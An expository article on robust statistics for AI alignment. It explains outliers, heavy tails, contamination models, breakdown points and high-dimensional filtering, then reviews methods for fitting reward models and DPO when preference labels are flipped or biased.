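# Robust statistics in AI alignment: outliers, heavy tails and contaminated data from preference labels to evaluation scores

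## Outliers, heavy tails and the estimators built to resist them

Robust statistics develops estimates that stay close to the truth when some of the data are wrong, adversarial or extreme. Its modern form dates from the 1960s. In 1960, the American statistician John Tukey pointed out that some standard procedures are extremely sensitive to departures from the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, even departures too slight to notice in the data (Huber, 2002, *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*). Peter Huber's 1964 paper *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (reprinted as Huber, 1992) derives estimators that lie between the mean and the median and are, in a precise sense, the most robust ones for normal data with some contamination. Frank Hampel developed the usual way of measuring how much a single observation affects an estimate.

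These tools are relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because nearly every stage of it involves averaging data that nobody has fully checked.

To align a language model, developers commonly start by collecting preference comparisons, in which a person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. They use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score $r$. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which answer A beats answer B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, so equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Next they train the language model, now called the policy (a probability distribution over answers), to maximize its average reward minus a penalty, $\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. The KL divergence measures how far the trained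 policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_0$, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers may then inspect or adjust the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer for each piece of text. Finally, they evaluate the model, typically by averaging scores over many test questions.

### Three ways for data to mislead

Random error is the mildest problem. Suppose many raters score the same answer, and their errors are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean of $n$ scores then has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as much data cuts the error to a tenth. The ordinary mean works well here, and it is the best estimator if the errors are normal.

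Collecting more data from the same source does not remove the error caused by contamination. In Huber's model, the data come from a mixture, $P=(1-\epsilon)X+\epsilon N$, where $X$ is the distribution of interest, $N$ can be any distribution, and $\epsilon$ is the contamination fraction. If $X$ has mean $\mu$ and $N$ has mean $\nu$, the sample mean converges to $\mu+\epsilon(\nu-\mu)$, a bias of $\epsilon(\nu-\mu)$.

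Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, use the strong contamination model, which is harsher than Huber's. An adversary inspects all $n$ good samples, then replaces up to $\epsilon n$ of them with arbitrary points. Huber's adversary can only add bad points, and must choose them without seeing the good ones. Annotators who click without reading fit Huber's model fairly well, since their mistakes don't depend on anyone else's answers. Someone with write access to the finished dataset fits the strong model, because they can overwrite the specific records that would have contradicted the false ones.

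With heavy tails, by contrast, every data point is genuine. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. A value ten standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in $10^{23}$ draws from a normal distribution, but about once in 4,800 draws from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks much the same near its center. Statisticians already disagreed in 1970 about how heavy the tails of real data are. Huber recalls that Tukey thought this t-distribution was too close to the normal to include in a simulation study, and that a few months later a senior statistician told Huber it was too long-tailed to be of practical interest.

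The three problems can produce identical data. A reward of 1,000 in a column of single digits may be a logging error, an attack, or the one answer where something important happened. Deleting it is right in the first two cases and wrong in the third, and we can't tell which case it is from the number alone.

### Ten numbers, and then some bad ones

Ten scores, listed in order of arrival, are 3, 5, 2, 7, 4, 6, 5, 6, 4 and 8. Their mean is 5. Replacing the first score with 1,000 raises the mean to 104.7, which is not close to any of the ten scores.

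Four alternatives do better. The median is the middle value, or the average of the two middle values when there is an even number of values. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values at each end, here one from each, and averages the rest. The Huber estimate is the number $T$ for which the deviations $x_i-T$ sum to zero after those above a cutoff $c$ are lowered to $c$ and those below $-c$ are raised to $-c$. It equals the mean when $c$ is very large and approaches the median as $c$ shrinks toward zero; the table uses $c=2$. Median of means splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. The table uses five blocks of two consecutive scores. Its later columns also change the third score, and then the fifth, to 1,000.

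| Estimator | Clean data | One bad value | Two bad values | Three bad values | Bad values needed to break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 104.7 | 204.5 | 304.1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 5 | 5.6 | 130.1 | 254.6 | 2 |
| Median of means | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 502.5 | 3 |
| Huber estimate | 5 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 5 |
| Median | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 5 |

The last column, divided by ten, is each estimator's breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must alter to push the estimate arbitrarily far away. *Breakdown and Groups* gives the formal definition, which goes back to Donoho and Huber in 1983. In a sample of size $n$, if $k$ is the smallest number of points that an opponent must alter to be able to move the estimate without limit, the breakdown point is $k/n$. For the mean it is $1/n$, which is close to zero for a large dataset. Huber (1984) proved in *Finite Sample Breakdown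 of M- and P-Estimators* that it is one half for estimators of Huber's type with a fixed cutoff.

Breakdown is a coarse measure, because an estimate can be badly wrong while its error is still finite. The median in the table moves from 5 to 6.5 well before it breaks down. Influence adds some detail by measuring how much an estimate changes when one data point is added, removed or reweighted. Tukey's sensitivity curve, a finite-sample version of Hampel's influence curve, adds one value $x$ to a sample of $n-1$ others and multiplies the resulting change in the estimate by $n$. For the mean, the result is $x$ minus the mean of the other values, which grows without limit as $x$ does. In the example, adding a score of 1,000 to the nine untouched scores gives 994.8. For the median, the result is 5 for any added score of 6 or more, including 1,000.

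An outlier can have a bounded but nonzero influence on an estimate even when the method discards it. In the second column, the trimmed mean drops the 1,000, yet the estimate rises from 5 to 5.6 because 1,000 has replaced 8 as the value dropped at the top, so 8 now counts. Tukey wanted to reduce the effect of extreme values without discarding them, so he proposed pulling each one in to the nearest remaining value, a procedure he named Winsorizing after a colleague. According to Huber, it turned out a few years later that plain trimming does what Winsorizing was supposed to do.

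The estimator with the highest breakdown point in the table is not always the best choice. Huber, who helped define the breakdown point, calls uncritical insistence on a value near 50% "just as foolish" as uncritical use of a procedure with a value below 5%. Resistance to outliers reduces precision on clean data. For a large normal sample, the variance of the median is $\pi/2$ times that of the mean, so the median needs about 57% more data for the same precision. This matters when data are expensive, as expert preference comparisons are, and the Huber estimate exists largely to reduce the amount of extra data needed.

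### Why fewer than half the blocks may go bad

Median of means appears often in machine learning. It resists outliers because one bad value can spoil only the mean of the block that contains it. With five blocks, the estimate is the third block mean in order of size. It can lie above every good block mean only if it and the two larger means all come from spoiled blocks, and the same reasoning applies to lying below them. With two or fewer spoiled blocks, the estimate therefore stays between the smallest and largest good block means. The same holds for any number of blocks $k$, as long as fewer than $k/2$ are spoiled.

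The error in a median-of-means estimate depends on how many blocks contain bad values, so an adversary does the most damage by putting each bad value in a different block. With 1,000 data points in 20 blocks, ten bad values in ten different blocks, or 1% of the data, are enough to break the estimate, while twenty in a single block would barely change it. Using more blocks lets the estimator tolerate more bad values but leaves fewer values to average in each block. The estimator is the mean when there is one block and the median when there are $n$ blocks, one per data point.

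Its main use, though, is for heavy tails with no bad data, and the best account of this is Lugosi and Mendelson's *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019). They ask what bound on the distance between an estimate and the true mean $\mu$ holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. If we know only that the distribution has finite variance $\sigma^2$, the ordinary mean of $n$ samples is guaranteed to have an error of at most $\sigma/\sqrt{n\delta}$, and for some distributions this bound is nearly exact.

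Median of means does better because it can tolerate some inaccurate block means. Write $m=n/k$ for the block size. By Chebyshev's inequality, which uses a variable's variance to bound the probability that it is far from its mean, each block mean is within $2\sigma/\sqrt{m}$ of $\mu$ with probability at least 3/4. The median can be outside this range only if at least half of the block means are. Since the blocks are independent, the probability of that is at most $e^{-k/8}$. Ignoring rounding, taking $k=8\log(1/\delta)$ gives an error of at most $\sigma\sqrt{32\log(1/\delta)/n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The dependence on $\delta$ is now logarithmic.

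With 1,000 data points and a tolerated failure rate of one in a hundred, the two formulas guarantee an error of at most $0.32\sigma$ for the mean and $0.38\sigma$ for median of means, so median of means offers no better guarantee. At a failure rate of one in a million, the bounds are $31.6\sigma$ and $0.66\sigma$. Median of means is therefore useful to people who need to be very sure, or who compute so many averages that rare failures become routine. Policy training, which repeatedly averages over batches of rewards, is a plausible example of the second case. Both bounds are worst-case guarantees, and on well-behaved data the mean is far more accurate than its bound suggests.

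The recipe has a catch, which is that the number of blocks depends on the chosen $\delta$. Lugosi and Mendelson show that some such dependence is unavoidable: if finite variance is the only assumption, no single estimator achieves the logarithmic rate across a wide range of confidence levels. Tails can also be so heavy that the variance is infinite. Median of means still works then, but more slowly. If only moments up to order 1.5 are finite, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, and halving it takes eight times the data where four times would normally do. (Telling from a sample how heavy the tail is happens to be a hard problem of its own.)

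The trimmed mean reaches the same logarithmic rate if the trimmed share is proportional to $\log(1/\delta)/n$, which shrinks as the sample grows. Lugosi and Mendelson count its resistance to adversarial contamination as a further advantage. For a single column of numbers with an occasional bad entry, the trimmed mean is probably the sensible first choice.

### From numbers to vectors

Activations and training gradients are vectors, often with a great many dimensions. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives 4,096 as an example. Methods that are reliable for a single variable can fail in that many dimensions.

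The obvious way to extend the median to many dimensions is to take it separately in each coordinate. Suppose the good data are normal with standard deviation 1 in every direction. Contamination at rate $\epsilon$ can shift each coordinate's median by a small amount proportional to $\epsilon$. But length in $d$ dimensions is the square root of the sum of $d$ squares, so if all the medians shift by this amount, the total error is proportional to $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. With 10% contamination, each median can shift by about 0.14. Over 4,096 coordinates, whose square root is 64, the total error can reach about 8.9.

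The geometric median, which treats the vector as a whole, is the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points. Unless it coincides with a data point, the unit vectors from it to the data points sum to zero, so a point a million units away pulls on it no harder than one nearby. A minority of bad points therefore cannot move it arbitrarily far, but they can still move it some distance. When the dimension $d$ is high, nearly all good points lie about $\sqrt{d}$ from their mean, in directions almost at right angles to one another. If the estimate moves a distance $t$ in some direction, each good point pulls it back with a force of only about $t/\sqrt{d}$, while bad points that all lie in that direction pull it forward with full force. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the points are bad, these forces balance when $t$ is roughly $\epsilon\sqrt{d}/(1-\epsilon)$, which is about 7 in the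 running example.

Diakonikolas and Kane describe the arrangement of bad points that causes these problems. The bad points all lie in one direction from the mean, at distance $\sqrt{d}$. No single bad point looks odd, because good points lie equally far out, and a rule that deletes distant points would delete good and bad alike. If the shared direction is the diagonal, along which all coordinates grow together, the plain mean is off by $0.1\times 64=6.4$, which is less than the error of either median. Robust methods do not always improve on the mean, and in this setting they do so only when the outliers are further out. At a hundred times the distance, the mean is off by 640, while the two medians barely change.

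Tukey's multivariate median keeps the error proportional to $\epsilon$ whatever the dimension. It has to be a good estimate along every direction at once, and finding it is NP-hard in general, so it is impractical for long vectors. For decades, the known estimators that were practical to compute had errors that grew with the dimension.

Filtering, which dates from 2016, got around this. It rests on a small calculation. Suppose a fraction $\epsilon$ of bad points shifts the mean by a distance $s$ in some direction. Those points must then lie, on average, at least $s/\epsilon$ away in that direction, so they add at least about $\epsilon(s/\epsilon)^2=s^2/\epsilon$ to the variance there. With 10% contamination and a shift of 1, that is an extra variance of 10 where clean data have 1. Bad points can hide their distance from the center, but they cannot move the mean far without stretching the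 data along some direction. The algorithm looks for the stretch:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the data, and find the direction of greatest variance (the top eigenvector).
2. If the variance in that direction is about what clean data would show, return the mean and stop.
3. Otherwise measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction, and remove the most extreme ones, for instance all those beyond a partly random threshold.
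4. Go back to the first step with the remaining points.

In the example with 10% of the points at distance 64, the variance along the shared direction is about 370, so the first pass detects these points. The filter also removes some good points, but Diakonikolas and Kane prove that a suitable removal rule takes out at least as many bad points as good ones on average, which is enough to control the final error. For data with normal-like tails, that error is proportional to $\epsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}$ and does not depend on the dimension.

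The proof requires two conditions. The first, called stability, is that after removing any $\epsilon$ share of the good points, the mean of the rest stays close to the true mean, and the variance stays close to its expected value in every direction. To check this, the user has to know roughly what variance to expect. Good data that vary a lot in some direction will trigger the filter just as an attack would.

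The second condition is sample size. For data with normal-like tails, the theoretical requirement is on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ points. With $d=4{,}096$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is around 400,000, ignoring constants. If we assume only that the covariance is bounded, the requirement falls to roughly $d/\epsilon$, or 40,000, but the error is larger. Anderson and colleagues had 800 training pairs for each behavior they studied. With 800 clean points in 4,096 dimensions and a true variance of 1 in every direction, random error alone puts the ordinary mean about 2.3 away from the true mean, and the largest sample variance in any direction is near 10.6. A filter calibrated to a variance of 1 would therefore start deleting good points immediately.

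Robust estimators have performed better in experiments than the theory guarantees. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) tightened the sample-size analysis, showed that filtering works under much weaker assumptions about the good data, and reported that it worked well on real data. Anderson and colleagues cite a later comparison in which several robust estimators tended to work even without many more points than dimensions, among them median of means and the Lee-Valiant estimator, which down-weights points far from a central region. The theorems should not be taken to cover samples that small relative to the dimension.

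For heavy-tailed data in many dimensions, a simpler method is to split the vectors into blocks, average each block and take the geometric median of the averages. The error bound then depends on the total variance over all coordinates but does not explicitly include the dimension. Lugosi and Mendelson's "tournament" estimator is more accurate. On heavy-tailed data it matches, up to constant factors, the accuracy that the sample mean achieves on normal data, but they present it more as a proof of what is possible than as a practical algorithm.

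The methods above treat each vector as either good or bad, but corruption can also affect single entries. Liu, Park and colleagues (2021) study an adversary who alters individual entries in *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption*. In 4,096 dimensions, changing one entry in every 4,096 is enough to corrupt every vector in the dataset, so a filter that removes whole corrupted vectors would leave no clean ones. The coordinate-wise median works better if the damage is spread evenly across coordinates, since each column still has very few bad entries. If the coordinates are related closely enough to repair the corrupted entries, Liu and colleagues recommend doing so before estimating the mean.

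### What robustness cannot supply

Without further assumptions, no estimator is reliable when half or more of the data are bad. Suppose half of a dataset is good, and an adversary fills the other half with an exact copy of the good half, moved a thousand units to the right. The dataset then contains two identical clouds of points, and there is no way to tell from the data alone which is real. A rule that picks the left cloud will be wrong whenever the right one is real. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as a small set of verified records or knowledge of which contributors to trust.

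When the contaminated fraction $\epsilon$ is below one half, some error still remains however much data one collects. For normal data with standard deviation 1, the minimum error is proportional to $\epsilon$, because an adversary can contaminate two normal distributions whose means differ by about that much so that the resulting mixtures are identical. The minimum is larger under weaker assumptions. If one knows only that the standard deviation is at most $\sigma$ in every direction, a fraction $\epsilon$ of genuine points might lie at a distance of about $\sigma/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and including or excluding them changes the mean by about $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$. No method can tell those points from planted ones. Ignoring constants, the minimum error at 1% contamination is about $0.01\sigma$ for normal data and $0.1\sigma$ when only the standard deviation is bounded, a tenfold difference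 due to the assumption about the tails.

Robust estimators also cannot remove a bias common to all the data. Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, let an adversary plant outliers and also shift every good point, by at most $\rho$ on average in any direction. Filters and related estimators still work, with an additional error proportional to $\rho$. This error is unavoidable because the adversary might have moved every point by $\rho$ in the same direction. For example, if every annotator slightly prefers longer answers, trimming outlying annotators will not reveal that bias.

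The other limit concerns the estimand, the quantity being estimated, and may well be the easier one to overlook in alignment work. The mean and the median estimate the same number on symmetric data but different numbers on skewed data. If a model gives a harmless answer in 99% of conversations and causes 100 units of harm in each of the remaining 1%, the mean harm is 1 unit per conversation. The median is 0, and so is the mean after trimming 5% from each end. A Huber estimate with a cutoff of 2 gives 0.02. Each of these robust estimates is sound for its own target, but they leave out all or nearly all of the expected harm, and collecting more data would not correct this.

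Tukey's working rule was to routinely compute both classical and robust estimates, to worry only when they differ enough to matter, and then to think hard. The finding in this example is that they differ completely.

Median of means is an intermediate case, because it estimates the mean provided the blocks are large enough for their averages to have lost most of the skew. In the example, a block of fewer than 69 conversations is more likely than not to contain no harmful one, so with many such blocks the estimate is almost always 0. With blocks of 100, the typical block contains one harmful conversation, and the estimate is 1, the correct value.

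## Fitting a reward model when some preference labels are wrong

A preference label has only two possible values, so a wrong label, such as a misclick, never looks extreme. It stands out only when it disagrees with a prediction of what it should have been, and that prediction usually comes from a model fitted to the same labels.

### How often labels are wrong

Annotators disagree a great deal, even when none of them tampers with labels on purpose. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images as well as text, experts judged long answers. They were unanimous on whether an answer was correct in 61% of cases at first, and in 75% after they were told to focus on major errors and omissions. Agreement on which of two answers was better rose from 63% to 75%. Vague instructions had evidently caused some of the disagreement, but the experts still disagreed in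 a quarter of cases.

Annotators can disagree without either being wrong, so their disagreement rate does not directly measure their error rate. If two annotators err independently on questions with a clear answer and disagree 25% of the time, each is wrong about 15% of the time. But the Bradley-Terry model also predicts disagreement without any errors. If the better answer wins 75% of comparisons, two faultless annotators disagree 37.5% of the time. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes the same distinction, reserving "noise" for mistakes and unclear guidelines and treating disagreement that comes from annotators' beliefs and experience as signal. The distinction matters in training. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to curate preference data, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tend to learn spurious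 cues such as text format.

Estimates of the error rate in a single dataset can differ widely. Anthropic's HH dataset contains over 170,000 dialogues with preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) puts its contamination at about 25%. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) flags 1.2% of it, along with 10.8% of a set of comparisons between summaries. Both HH figures depend on how strongly a fitted model contradicts the labels and on a constant that the user sets, so neither measures the error rate the way careful relabeling would.

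### What random flips do, and what patterned flips do

Developers usually fit a reward model by minimizing the logistic loss $\ell(m)=-\log p$. Here $m$ is the margin, the score of the answer marked better minus the score of the other, and $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$ is the label's probability under the Bradley-Terry model. The slope of the loss has size $1-p$, which is how strongly each label pushes its margin upward. This is 0.01 for a label to which the model gives 99% and 0.99 for one to which it gives 1%, so one label of the second kind offsets 99 of the first. The logistic loss is much safer than squared error because the size of its slope never exceeds 1, however wrong the label is, but it doesn't shrink for labels that are badly wrong.

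Now suppose each label flips at random with probability $\epsilon$. An answer whose true chance of winning is $p$ then wins in the data with probability

$$q=(1-\epsilon)p+\epsilon(1-p).$$

With $p=0.90$ and a flip rate of $\epsilon=0.2$, we get $q=0.72+0.02=0.74$. The log-odds, which the Bradley-Terry model treats as the difference in reward, fall from 2.20 to 1.05. The better answer still gets the higher reward. Because $q-\tfrac12=(1-2\epsilon)(p-\tfrac12)$, $q$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$ for any flip rate below 50%.

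Random flips shrink large reward differences proportionally more than small ones. If they halved every reward instead, the effect on policy training would be the same as doubling the penalty $\beta$, and a developer could compensate by lowering $\beta$. At a 20% flip rate, a true difference of 0.41 becomes 0.24, while a difference of 4.60 becomes 1.35, and no difference can exceed 1.39. The distinction between a slightly better answer and a vastly better one mostly disappears. The shrunken differences also no longer add up along a chain of answers as Bradley-Terry scores must, so the fitted scores are a compromise that depends on which pairs the annotators compared. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that in a linear reward model with symmetrically distributed features, random flips shorten the weight vector without changing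 its direction.

Label errors that depend on the content of the answers can reverse the reward model's ranking. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer in 20% of the cases where they should have preferred the shorter one, and never make the opposite mistake. A short answer that should be preferred 60% of the time is then preferred only 48% of the time. Only 12% of the labels on such pairs are wrong, but the reward model scores the longer answer higher, and more labels with the same bias would only strengthen the evidence for that wrong ranking.

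A bias toward whichever answer appears first does no such harm if the order is random. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that these one-sided errors then amount to random flips at the average error rate, because swapping the two answers reverses the label. They also mention an annotator who favors GPT-4's answers over an older model's regardless of quality. As in the length example, that bias stays with the answer when the order changes, so random ordering does not remove it.

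### Correcting for a known flip rate

The oldest remedy is label smoothing, which treats every label as if it were partly its opposite:

$$L_{\text{smooth}}=(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(m)+\epsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

The pull becomes $1-p-\epsilon$. It reaches zero at $p=1-\epsilon$ and then turns negative, so at $\epsilon=0.2$ no label can push its margin above 1.39. This stops a flexible model from becoming certain because of one record. It also adds to the shrinkage, because the observed 0.74 becomes a target of 0.644, which lowers the log-odds further, from 1.05 to 0.59.

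The corrected loss subtracts the second term instead of adding it, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out:

$$L_{\text{corr}}=\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(m)-\epsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

Averaged over random flips, the terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel, leaving $\frac{(1-\epsilon)^2-\epsilon^2}{1-2\epsilon}\,\ell(m)=\ell(m)$, the loss on clean labels. For a single pair, this is the same as solving the earlier formula for $p$, which gives $p=(q-\epsilon)/(1-2\epsilon)$ and turns 0.74 back into 0.90. The same algebra works for an automatic checker that errs at a known, constant rate. However, dividing by $1-2\epsilon$ multiplies the variance of the estimate by $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$, which is 2.8 at a 20% flip rate and 25 at 40%. At 50% the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information.

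The flip rate is rarely known, and a wrong guess distorts the correction. If the developer assumes 10% in the example, the corrected probability is 0.80. If they assume 30%, it is 1.10, which is impossible, and the fitted margin grows without limit. A developer can estimate the rate by including control pairs with an obvious answer. Two hundred of them would measure a 20% rate to within about 3 points (one standard error), but the estimate applies to the other pairs only if annotators err equally often on hard questions, which seems unlikely.

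The corrected loss has a second problem even when the rate is right. The size of its gradient with respect to the reward difference is $1-p+\epsilon/(1-2\epsilon)$, which at $\epsilon=0.2$ never falls below 0.33, so labels the model already fits keep pushing the two rewards apart. Across many labels on similar pairs, these pushes balance, but a language model large enough to fit each comparison separately can keep lowering the loss forever.

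Researchers have tested most of these corrections in direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, using $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ as the reward of answer $y$. Luo and colleagues flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-rated answers, and trained the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B on them. They compared each resulting policy with one trained by DPO on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means the flips did no harm. At 30% flips, the win rate was 34.5% for plain DPO, 29.9% for smoothing and 40.0% for the corrected loss, even though both corrections were given the true flip rate. This order is what the algebra suggests, and the corrected loss closed about a third of the gap between plain DPO and 50%.

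### Giving each comparison its own error term

R3M, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, needs no flip rate. It adds to each comparison $i$ an error term $\delta_i$ that can explain the label away, and charges for using it:

$$\min_{r,\,\delta}\;\sum_i\Big[-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(m_i+\delta_i)}}+\lambda|\delta_i|\Big].$$

Training alternates between setting each error term to its best value for the current rewards, $\delta_i=\max\{\log(1/\lambda-1)-m_i,\,0\}$, and taking an ordinary gradient step on the reward model with the error terms fixed. If $\lambda=0.7$, the error term is zero as long as the model gives the label a probability of at least 30%. Below 30%, the error term makes up the shortfall exactly, so the pull stays at 0.7. R3M is therefore the logistic loss with its pull capped at $\lambda$, much as the Huber estimate caps deviations at $c$. A cap below 0.5 also reduces the pull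 of labels the model mildly agrees with.

The accompanying theorem's error bound goes to zero only if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A fixed share of careless annotators produces a fixed share of errors, so the bound does not go to zero in that case. The theorem also sets the penalty at the equivalent of $\lambda=1$, where the formula above gives zero for every error term. It therefore bounds the error of the ordinary fit, and the evidence for R3M comes from experiments.

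Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M against the standard logistic loss on three simulated robots, with three kinds of label error. They reported scores as a fraction of the return achieved with the true reward. When errors were most common on pairs of clips with similar true reward, the Ant robot scored 0.85 with R3M and 0.67 with the baseline at a medium noise level. R3M also usually helped when the simulated annotators gave too much weight to the end of each clip. Both methods performed poorly when a quarter of the labels were flipped, starting with the pairs whose true rewards differed most. R3M then scored 0.21, 0.26 and 0.16 on the three robots, and the baseline scored 0.09, 0.21 and 0.08.

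They also trained Llama-2 7B with DPO on the HH dialogues and the summaries, using the original labels. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the results on 800 prompts for each task. R3M beat the starting model 64.1% of the time on dialogue and 62.1% on summaries, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for plain DPO. An alternative that trains once, deletes the comparisons with a low fitted margin and trains again did as well on summaries (62.6%) but worse on dialogue (55.1%), and took twice as much compute. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so R3M's lead over DPO is plausible, but its lead over the closest rivals is not established. R3M stayed ahead of DPO when the team flipped extra labels at random.

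### Losses that ignore what they cannot fit

Even with a cap on each label's influence, a strongly contradicted label can keep the maximum influence on the fit. Redescending estimators avoid this because a point's influence falls back to zero when the point is distant enough. Fujisawa and colleagues proved that five common DPO losses, including the smoothed and corrected ones, lack this property.

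Symmetric losses are one way to limit the effect of wrong labels. A loss on the reward margin $m$ between the preferred and rejected responses is symmetric if $\ell(m)+\ell(-m)$ equals a constant $K$, as with the sigmoid loss $\ell(m)=1/(1+e^m)$. If $R$ is the average loss on clean labels and each label is flipped at random with probability $\epsilon$, the expected average loss is $(1-\epsilon)R+\epsilon(K-R)=(1-2\epsilon)R+\epsilon K$. When $\epsilon<1/2$, the same reward model minimizes both losses, so $\epsilon$ doesn't need to be known. The gradient of the sigmoid loss with respect to $m$ has magnitude $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label, so it is small when the model strongly agrees or strongly disagrees with that label.

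| Loss | Pull when the model gives the label 99% | 50% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing, $\epsilon=0.2$ | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Corrected, $\epsilon=0.2$ | 0.34 | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| R3M, $\lambda=0.7$ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Nishimori and colleagues first tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. With 40% of labels flipped at random, reward models trained with the logistic loss ordered 58.3% of test pairs correctly, and those trained with the sigmoid loss 68.8%. They then trained Llama-3.2 3B on 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with reference answers. As the flip rate rose from zero to 40%, the win rate fell from 60.3% to 55.5% for DPO and from 63.3% to 60.7% for the sigmoid loss. The corrected loss, again given the true flip rate,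 had a win rate of 55.2% at 40% flips, no better than DPO. The sigmoid loss was already ahead without added flips, so resistance to them can't explain all of its advantage.

Symmetric losses don't recover the size of the reward. They push the margin between two responses outward without limit whether annotators split 55 to 45 or 95 to 5, so the minimizer ranks the responses correctly but the distances between their rewards are meaningless. Those distances matter in policy training, which balances reward against the KL penalty.

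Hölder-DPO, the alternative from Fujisawa and colleagues, multiplies the influence of each flipped label by $p^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that label. With the default $\gamma=2$, a label given 1% probability keeps a ten-thousandth of its influence. The method also estimates the flip rate. On movie reviews generated by GPT2-large, the estimates were accurate up to 20% and then leveled off. With 40% of labels flipped, the estimate was 24% at $\gamma=2$, 31% at $\gamma=4$ and 44% at $\gamma=8$. On a cleaned version of HH, the default setting recovered the injected rate almost perfectly. The 25% estimate for the original HH could therefore be about right or much too low.

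### Reweighting comparisons in DPO

The newest methods try to estimate how far to trust each label. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) weighs three possibilities: the label is right, it is reversed, or the pair is really a tie. After a warm-up with plain DPO, the algorithm standardizes each margin with a running mean and variance, converts it into three weights, and uses them to mix the normal loss, the reversed loss and a loss that shrinks the margin. The tie weight responds only slightly to human disagreement. On MultiPref, which has several annotators per comparison, it averaged 0.081 where the annotators were unanimous and 0.100 where most of them called a tie.

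Luo and colleagues give each comparison a single weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and model the probability of its label as $w_ip_i+(1-w_i)(1-p_i)$. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, one half makes the comparison irrelevant, and 0 reverses it. Their method, RW-DPO, works as follows:

1. Train with plain DPO and set every weight to 1.
2. Divide each margin by a robust measure of spread, the median absolute deviation times 1.48.
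3. Leave the weight at 1 unless the standardized margin is below a cutoff (−0.85 in the language-model runs), and reduce it further the stronger the contradiction.
4. Train with the new weights and repeat.

In the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, RW-DPO had win rates of 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% against clean-label DPO at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and PLC-DPO had win rates of 53.7%, 54.2% and 54.0%. Both methods had slightly higher win rates at 30% than at 10%, while plain DPO's fell from 45.9% to 34.5%.

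It is less clear that either method succeeded by finding the wrong labels. Luo and colleagues measured how much of each method's total correction fell on flipped pairs. With 10% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO's share was 10%, the same as chance, and it also matched chance at 20% and 30%. RW-DPO's share was higher, at 26% to 51%, yet the two methods' win rates were practically equal. Both methods also beat clean-label DPO when no labels were flipped (53.8% and 52.8%). Some of the gain probably comes from keeping the policy from fitting any comparison too closely, whether or not its label is wrong. The win rates also warrant caution because they all rely on one reward model, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, as the judge.

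### Shared errors, and correct labels that look wrong

If three annotators each err independently 20% of the time on a clear question, their majority vote is wrong 10% of the time. With five annotators, it is wrong 6% of the time. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lists MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM as public datasets with labels from several annotators, and uses the annotators' votes as soft labels. Adding more votes does not correct a bias that the annotators share.

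Reweighting doesn't help much either, because the weights come from a model that has learned the bias. Replacing $\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$ and $p$ with $1-p$ leaves the formula for $q$ unchanged, so reliable labels on one preference produce the same data as reversed labels on the opposite preference. Luo and colleagues describe a case where a minority of labels are flipped, all in one region of the feature space. These flips pull the first DPO fit toward the wrong direction, and RW-DPO then stays near it. In their simulations with feature-dependent flips, the fitted direction was off by 0.59 radians for DPO and 0.57 for RW-DPO, compared with 0.15 with correct labels. Cho and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness when the policy and the starting model share systematic errors.

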